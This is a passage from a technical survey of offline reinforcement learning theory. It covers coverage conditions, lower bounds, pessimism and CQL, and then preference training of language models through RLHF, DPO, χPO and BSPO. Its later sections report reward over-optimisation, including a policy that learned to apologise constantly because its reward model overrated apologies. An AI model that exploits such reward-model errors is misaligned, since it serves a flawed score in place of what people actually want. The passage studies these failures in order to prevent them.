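These results left open whether completeness could replace the density ratios, the gap and the regulariser. Liu and colleagues showed in 2026 that it cannot. Their theorem assumes that the class is complete and contains $Q^*$, and that the data cover the optimal policy. They count visits over all $H$ steps, so a policy's occupancy sums to $H$ instead of 1, and they divide the coverage coefficient by $H$ to compensate. Their coefficients are therefore on the same scale as those in this report, but smaller by a factor of $H$ than in work that uses such occupancies without dividing.

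In their hard problem, a learner starts by choosing between actions $u$ and $v$. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in a large "left" group. The other pays 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$ and leads to a random state in an equally large "right" group. Every state in the left group leads to one final state, and every state in the right group to another. At the final states the learner has three actions:

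| Final state | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The roles of $x$ and $y$ may also be swapped at both states. The optimal policy goes right and then takes $z$, for an expected return of $3/2+\Delta$. A learner that knew the rewards of $x$ and $y$ could go left and earn $3/2$, so the $Q^*$ values of the two first actions differ by only $\Delta$.

The class is complete. It contains four functions, because either first action can lead right and $x$ and $y$ can swap roles. Each function gives every state in the two large groups a value of 1, so you can't tell from its value which group a state belongs to.

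The behaviour policy picks $u$ and $v$ equally often and always takes $z$ at the end, so $C^*=2$. The records are separate transitions, each containing either a first action, its reward and the next state; a state from one of the groups and the final state it leads to; or the reward of $z$.

The learner has to take $z$ at the end, since the data contain no records of $x$ and $y$ and one of them costs 2. But $z$ pays only on the right, so a wrong first choice now costs $1+\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$. There are two ways to find the right action. The learner can compare the rewards of $u$ and $v$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records. It can also wait until a state that followed a first action turns up again in a record that shows its final state. As with shared birthdays, this takes about $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ records. To bring the average loss below $\varepsilon$, any algorithm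 needs at least on the order of

$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|},\;\frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

records. The factor $1/\varepsilon$ comes from a version in which the hard part occurs in only a fraction $4\varepsilon$ of the episodes, so most of the data are uninformative.

With a trillion states and $\Delta=0.001$, the constants in the proof imply an average loss of more than 0.25, out of an optimal return of 1.501, even with 15,000 records of each kind. In an ordinary bandit, a learner that cannot tell apart two actions whose values differ by 0.001 loses at most 0.001.

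Whole trajectories would solve this problem, because the learner could see which first action ended on the right. Liu and colleagues therefore add many intermediate steps at which the behaviour policy often takes an action that reshuffles the two groups. The required number of trajectories is then at least of order $\min\{2^H,\sqrt{|\mathcal S|},1/\Delta^2\}/\varepsilon$, divided by a polynomial in $H$, and the coefficient is still at most 4.

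The lower bound does not contradict the 2021 guarantee of Xie and colleagues. For that guarantee to apply, the function class would have to include the Q-function of the policy that always takes $z$, which is 0 for the left group and 1 for the right. Since nobody knows the groups in advance, the class would need a function for every possible division of the states, and the logarithm of its size would grow in proportion to $|\mathcal S|$.

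The table lists the new result alongside the earlier ones. "Enough" means the number of records doesn't have to grow with the number of states.

| The class contains | Data cover | Further assumption | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | Every possible next state, under the stricter condition | None | Yes |
| The Q-function of every policy | All policies | None | No |
| $Q^*$ | All policies | Completeness | Yes |
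| The Q-function of every policy | One good policy | Completeness | Yes |
| $Q^*$ | The optimal policy | Completeness, linear class | Yes |
| $Q^*$ | The optimal policy | Completeness, general class | No |
| $Q^*$ | The optimal policy | Density ratios, and a gap or regulariser | Yes |

The linear case is a 2024 result by Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra.

A value gap restores the guarantee only relative to the optimal policy. Liu and colleagues change the hard problem so that $u$ always gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and $v$ with probability 0.5, whichever of them leads right. A learner can now tell the two rewards apart with a few hundred records, but this no longer reveals which action leads right. The policy that goes right and takes $z$ is still well covered, yet to match it a learner still needs a number of records that grows with the number of states. Methods that are given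 only a class containing $Q^*$ therefore cannot, in general, have the guarantee relative to every covered policy that LCB and the method of Xie and colleagues both have.

### Two kinds of pessimism

Even where learning is possible, the usual form of pessimism in this approach can choose badly. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one state, two actions and two Q-functions that the data have not ruled out. With their gap parameter set to 0.01, the values are:

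| | Action $x$ | Action $y$ | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second function | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Worst case | 0.49 | 0 | |

Policy-centric pessimism picks the action with the highest worst-case value, which is $x$. Value-centric pessimism picks the function with the lower maximum and acts greedily on it, so it chooses $y$. Choosing $x$ loses 0.02 if the second function is true, and choosing $y$ loses 1 if the first is true.

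Methods that search for $Q^*$ use the second kind because, in a problem with many steps, a candidate for $Q^*$ gives the return of only its own greedy policy. The candidates therefore do not directly give the worst case of an arbitrary policy.

The remedy by Liu and colleagues considers every model, meaning a full set of rewards and transitions, whose optimal Q-function is still a candidate. Let $\pi_M$ be the optimal policy of model $M$ and $J_M$ the return in it. The algorithm picks a random mixture $\rho$ of policies that solves

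$$\min_\rho\max_M\Big\{J_M(\pi_M)-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}[J_M(\pi)]-\eta\max_f D^{\pi_M}(f,M)\Big\},$$

where $D^{\pi_M}(f,M)$ is the squared average Bellman error of candidate $f$ in model $M$, along the path of $\pi_M$, and $\eta$ is a weight. The first two terms are the loss if $M$ is true. The last one makes a model count for less if the candidates disagree with it, as they tend to do when the data cover its optimal policy poorly.

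As a second example, suppose one candidate gives $x$ a value of 1 and $y$ a value of 0, the other reverses them, and both give a third action $z$ a value of 0.99. Adopting either candidate and acting greedily risks a loss of 1. The new rule picks $z$, which is not optimal under either candidate but loses only 0.01.

The loss of the chosen mixture is at most the value of this minimax problem plus $\eta$ times the estimation error, which is the largest disagreement with the true model. A value gap or a regulariser keeps the minimax value small. For continuous actions, where no gap exists, it is enough for the value to fall sufficiently fast as the action moves away from the best one. Completeness or density ratios keep the estimation error small. So does a structural condition called low Bellman rank, if the data contain pairs of independent records from the same randomly drawn policy. The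 learner can then multiply two independent Bellman errors instead of squaring one, which cancels the noise.

Any condition from the first group works with any from the second, which gives nine combinations, two of them already known. For the known combination that assumes a gap, the new method adapts to the gap of the true $Q^*$ without knowing its size, whereas the 2022 method needed to know the size or interact with the environment. Solving the minimax problem exactly is computationally hard, and Liu and colleagues suggest approximating it with an actor-critic method similar to ATAC. They have not shown that their measure of difficulty is the best possible.

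### A bound for CQL

The same analysis gives the first bound on how many records CQL needs beyond the tabular case. Theorem 23 in Liu and colleagues covers a version with KL regularisation. The policy's return is

$$J_\tau(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(r_h-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a given reference policy and $\tau$ the KL weight. The value of a state under a candidate $f$ is $f(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{f(s,a)/\tau}$. With $\tau=1$ and a uniform reference, this is the log-sum-exp in CQL($\mathcal H$) minus a constant. The theorem's version of CQL minimises

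$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[f(s)-f(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(f(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal T}f(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\hat{\mathcal T}f$ is the best prediction of the targets within a second class $\mathcal G$. Dividing by $2\lambda$ gives the usual form, with one half in front of the squared error and $\alpha=1/(2\lambda)$ in front of the penalty.

The theorem has four conditions:

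- The class contains the optimal Q-function of the regularised problem.
- $\mathcal G$ contains the Bellman update of every function in the class.
- The data come from an actual policy or a mixture of policies, so that the states recorded at each step are those the previous step's decisions lead to.
- The guarantee concerns the regularised return $J_\tau$, and its comparator $\pi^*$ is the best policy by that measure.

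The third condition explains why CQL's penalty produces pessimism here. If $f$ nearly satisfies the Bellman equation, $f(s,a)$ is close to the reward plus the value of the next state. The penalty is then roughly the average of $f(s)-f(s')$ minus the average reward, and the average reward does not depend on $f$. When the recorded next states are distributed like the states of the following step, the differences telescope, leaving only the value of the starting state divided by $H$. Minimising the penalty therefore lowers $f(s_1)$, which is value-centric pessimism.

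With $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$ and $L=\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)$, the bound is

$$J_\tau(\pi^*)-J_\tau(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{H^4}{\tau^2}\Big(\frac{H^2L}{\alpha n}+\alpha HC^*\Big).$$

The first term is the sampling error and the second is the cost of the penalty. A fixed $\alpha$ leaves the second term in place however many records there are, as in the bandit where CQL never fully switched to an action that always pays. The two terms balance when $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{HL/(C^*n)}$, so the best $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The loss is then at most of order

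$$\frac{H^4}{\tau^2}\sqrt{\frac{H^3C^*L}{n}}.$$

The count-based modification of CQL shrinks the penalty as $1/n$, which is too fast by this bound as well. The best $\alpha$ also depends on the unknown $C^*$, so nobody can set $\alpha$ exactly.

The bound also requires an impractical amount of data. With $H=10$, $\tau=0.1$, $C^*=2$ and $L=20$, it falls below the largest possible return of 10 only after about 400 trillion records, ignoring the constant factor.

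The choice of reference policy matters for coverage because the comparator takes every action that the reference does. Suppose the reference in the bandit is uniform, $\tau=0.1$, and C's reward is always 0. The comparator then takes C about 0.2% of the time. Since C never appears in the data, $C^*$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. A uniform reference therefore again requires CQL's original coverage assumption at the states the comparator visits. If the reference is instead the behaviour policy, the comparator takes A 59.5% of the time and B 40.5%, and $C^*$ is about 2. But this comparator earns 0.54 in plain reward, while always taking B earns 0.6.

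A smaller $\tau$ brings the comparator closer to the best policy, but the bound grows as $1/\tau^2$, so the guarantee disappears as $\tau$ goes to zero. This is unavoidable, because the lower bound shows that these assumptions are insufficient without a regulariser. A user who cares about plain return has to balance the two effects, since the regulariser adds at most $\tau$ times the comparator's total divergence from the reference to the loss. If coverage and the other conditions hold for every $\tau$, the best $\tau$ shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$, and so does the bound on the loss. Halving that bound then takes 64 times as many records. With density ratios, Liu and colleagues obtain a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for plain return, which means 16 times as many.

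The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimiser over the whole class. CQL's gradient training doesn't guarantee this, and the bound doesn't cover the separate policy network that CQL uses for continuous actions.

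## 2022 to 2026: coverage in training language models from preferences

A large language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Many papers instead treat the whole response as one action, so each prompt involves a single decision, as in a contextual bandit. The transitions within a response are already known, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so the data are needed only to learn which responses are good.

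Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, which are responses written by people or stronger models. This is behaviour cloning with expert-only coverage, so the model can perform nearly as well as the demonstrators but cannot learn whether another response would have been better.

Developers then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The usual statistical model, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,a)$ and that

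$$\Pr(a\text{ beats }b\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer a response 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher than the alternative's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model $\hat r$ to human comparisons of responses and train the policy to maximise $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the fine-tuned model. The policy can generate new responses during training, but nobody rates them, so the reward data stay fixed, as in offline reinforcement learning.

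Like action C in the bandit, a response unlike any that people rated may have an inaccurate estimated reward, and training favours the responses with the highest estimates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept apologising, and training collapsed. This failure is called reward over-optimisation.

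### A CQL penalty on tokens

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, applied offline reinforcement learning to individual tokens. Their method, ILQL, builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids taking a maximum over unsupported actions by fitting the state value $V$ to the Q-values of recorded actions with a regression that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If underestimates are penalised nine times as heavily, $V$ in the 100-record bandit is 0.57, between the average of 0.52 and the best recorded mean of 0.6.

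ILQL does not train a separate policy. It adjusts the probabilities of a cloned model $\hat\pi_\beta$ while generating text:

$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid h)\,e^{(Q(h,a)-V(h))/\tau},$$

where $h$ is the text so far. The cloned model gives a small probability even to absurd tokens, for which $Q$ may be badly wrong. Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 100,000, its advantage $Q-V$ is overestimated at 3, and all other advantages are zero. With $\tau=0.25$, the exponential multiplies its weight by about 163,000, and the model picks it 62% of the time.

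To prevent this, Snell and colleagues add CQL's log-sum-exp penalty with weight $\alpha$. On tokens, this penalty is the cross-entropy loss of language modelling, with Q-values in place of the model's outputs. Any small $\alpha$ below 1 usually worked when the penalised values were combined with the cloned model, but using the values alone required careful tuning of $\alpha$.

One test of ILQL used the small model GPT-2 in a game where the agent asks questions about a hidden image and loses a point each turn until the image can be identified from the dialogue. A second version also subtracts 2 points for each "yes" or "no" answer, which questions in the recorded dialogues often received.

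| Method | Original reward | With the yes/no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 |
| One step of policy improvement | −5.14 | −5.91 |
| CQL on tokens | – | −7.32 |
| Cloning only high-reward dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 |
| Cloning all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 |

The recorded dialogues were already close to optimal for the original reward, and no method clearly beat cloning on it. Using rewards helped when the recorded behaviour was poor for the task, as the theory of expert data predicts. CQL was again sensitive to its settings, and its score varied about four times as much across them as ILQL's did.

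### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is expensive because it has to sample responses throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both the sampling and the separate reward model. The policy that solves the KL-penalised problem for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}$, so every policy implies a reward, $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model and maximises the probability of the recorded choices:

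$$\sum_{(x,a^+,a^-)}\log\sigma\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid x)}\Big),$$

where $a^+$ is the response the rater preferred.

DPO and RLHF are equivalent if the learned reward is right for every response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Importance of Online Data* that they can differ if the reward is accurate only on average over the reference policy's responses. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy never gives the third. Suppose it gives the other two equally often, and both have a true reward of 0. With $\tau=0.1$, a policy's implied reward can be only 0.01 too low for each of these two while the policy gives each a probability of 0.452 instead of 0.5. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which nobody has rated. The KL divergence is then infinite,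 so the penalised return is minus infinity. A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the divergence would be large but finite.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. Up to constants, Song and colleagues bound the loss in penalised return by

$$C_{\mathrm{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for RLHF}.$$

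$C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ across all policies, so DPO needs all-policy coverage. $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the largest ratio across policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R$ and $R$, no policy can gain more than $2R$ over the reference, so the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective has a divergence of at most $2R/\tau$.

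This restriction is weak. With $R=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the limit is 20, and a policy stays within it even if it always gives a response to which the reference policy assigns a probability of 1 in 485 million. $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is then at least 485 million. Song and colleagues note that the ratio can grow exponentially, and conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot achieve a useful single-policy guarantee.

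HyPO adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on new, unrated samples from the policy. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and three seeds, HyPO's summaries won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO. The KL divergence from the reference was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO.

Collecting new ratings can help much more than only sampling new responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses in each round. Each update moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better. For a coverage coefficient $C$ and an error $\varepsilon$, this takes about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, whereas any learner limited to the initial policy's responses needs on the order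 of $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 460 comparisons versus a million, ignoring constants. The result assumes a linear model of the policy and raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### A chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replaced the KL penalty. Their objective is

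$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\alpha\,\bar C^\pi,\qquad \bar C^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\Big].$$

The quantity $\bar C^\pi$ is an average version of the concentrability coefficient. If the reference policy matches the recorded frequencies, it equals $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}+1$, so for single decisions, penalising it gives the same problem that CQL solves.

The chi-squared penalty works because it grows faster than the error it has to cover. Let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square reward error on the reference policy's responses. On the responses of another policy $\pi$, the average error is at most $\sqrt{\bar C^\pi}\,\epsilon$. The learned policy may be overestimated by that much, but it also pays $\alpha\bar C^\pi$, and

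$$\sqrt{\bar C^\pi}\,\epsilon-\alpha\,\bar C^\pi\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon^2}{4\alpha}$$

however large $\bar C^\pi$ is. The learned policy's coverage drops out, as it does in the proof for lower-confidence-bound learning, and only the comparator's remains. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so it cannot cancel an error that grows with the square root.

Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The added $z$ supplies the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm keeps every probability positive, which DPO's derivation requires. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, implied rewards differ by at most $V_{\max}$, and the policy class $\Pi$ contains the solution of the penalised problem, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ and a well-chosen $\alpha$,

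$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\bar C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for the comparator $\pi$. This is the single-policy guarantee that the 2020 theorems for CQL lack. The best $\alpha$ depends on the unknown $\bar C^\pi$. Without that knowledge, a standard choice gives a bound for every comparator at once, but with $\bar C^\pi$ in place of its square root. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses differ in reward by 5, the worse one wins only 0.7% of comparisons, so the data say little about the exact size of the gap.

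An example shows the difference from KL. The reference policy has four possible responses. It gives a safe one, worth 0.5, half the time, and two rare ones, worth 1 and 0, with probability $1/(2n)$ each. The rest of the time it gives a fourth, also worth 0. With $n=100$ comparisons, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response, and a learner may then guess wrongly which of the two is better. After a wrong guess, DPO with $\tau=0.1$ gives the worthless rare response 60% of the time, and its average value is 0.30 below that of the safe response. No value of $\tau$ brings DPO's shortfall below 0.08. With $\alpha=0.1$, χPO gives the worthless rare response 3% of the time and has a shortfall of 0.03.

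Huang and colleagues also compared the methods on the Reddit summaries, using a one-billion-parameter model and three seeds. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's summary to a baseline, in percent.

| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
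| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The two methods performed about equally at their best settings, but χPO was more robust to long training and a weak penalty. This matters because developers cannot set the penalty weight from theory.

The guarantee assumes that the reference policy produced the rated responses. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that this assumption is often false. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Their method, PEPO, trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses that have a high probability under all of them. PEPO has a single-policy guarantee without the assumption, but only in the tabular setting,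 with finite sets of prompts and responses.

### Penalising unsupported tokens

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps RLHF's sampling but changes the value function. It treats a token as supported if it could follow the text so far in the reward model's training data. Unsupported tokens get the lowest possible value, and the other tokens get the usual Bellman update. This method has the same fixed point as SVR, one of CQL's successors. Dai and colleagues prove that policy improvement then steadily improves the policy until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens.

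The method, BSPO, estimates support with a second reward-model output that predicts the next token. Predicted probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice BSPO needs a threshold below which a token counts as unsupported.

To measure over-optimisation, the BSPO experiments used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on 30,000 comparisons it had labelled. A small model agreed with the large one on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses, but on only 58.1% when the responses contained unsupported tokens (chance is 50%). During ordinary RLHF, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as over-optimisation began. With BSPO it stayed low, and the large model's scores kept rising for all three sizes of small model. Most of the five alternatives, including a KL penalty and two ways of combining four reward models, still over-optimised. Combining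 reward models can fail because all of them may overrate the same unfamiliar response.

Dai and colleagues caution that real raters are less consistent than a model. BSPO also assumes a well-trained reward model, and a new kind of prompt may have no supported response.

### One judgement for a whole trajectory

In longer tasks, a rater may judge only the finished result. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study $H$-step problems in which each recorded trajectory has a single score, equal on average to the sum of its hidden step rewards. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits step rewards that add up to the scores and, like ATAC, trains a policy against a pessimistic critic. With a function class that contains the true rewards and is Bellman complete, its loss is at most of order

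$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n}}$$

for $n$ trajectories, ignoring logarithms, and a lower bound matches the dependence on $H$ and $n$. With rewards at every step, the known lower bound on the number of trajectories grows as $H^3$, so a single score multiplies it by $H$. If raters only choose between two trajectories, the leading term stays the same, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

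Single-policy coverage is not enough when the goal is for every step to succeed and the label records only whether they all did. Ren and Xie construct problems with $C^*\le2$, so each right action appears in at least half of the records for its step. With 30 steps, any learner given fewer than 268 million trajectories can still lose at least 1/8 of the largest possible return. In the earlier two-step example, a learner could combine the right actions from different records because each step had its own reward. Here the learner can't tell which step of a failed trajectory went wrong.

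### What the preferences have to reflect

All these preference guarantees assume that each response or trajectory has one true reward and that raters' choices follow it. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough without this assumption. They consider arbitrary preferences, where the goal is a policy that no rival beats on average. They construct two problems and show that any learner falls short by at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons it has, even though the best policy's coverage coefficient is at most 2.

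A small example shows why. Suppose raters compare only responses A and B, each of which wins half the time, and never see a third response, C. C might always beat A but lose to B 60% of the time. A policy that no response beats more than half the time must then choose B at least five times in six. If A and B swap roles, it must choose A at least five times in six. The comparison data is the same in both cases, and no policy can meet both requirements. If a single true reward determined the preferences, neither case could occur, because A and B would have equal rewards and C would do equally well against each.

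The assumption can also hold when the reward itself is wrong. If 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the Bradley–Terry reward of the wrong answer is higher by 0.41. More comparisons make that estimate more precise but don't correct the raters' preference, so a policy that gives the wrong answer still counts as the better one in every bound above.
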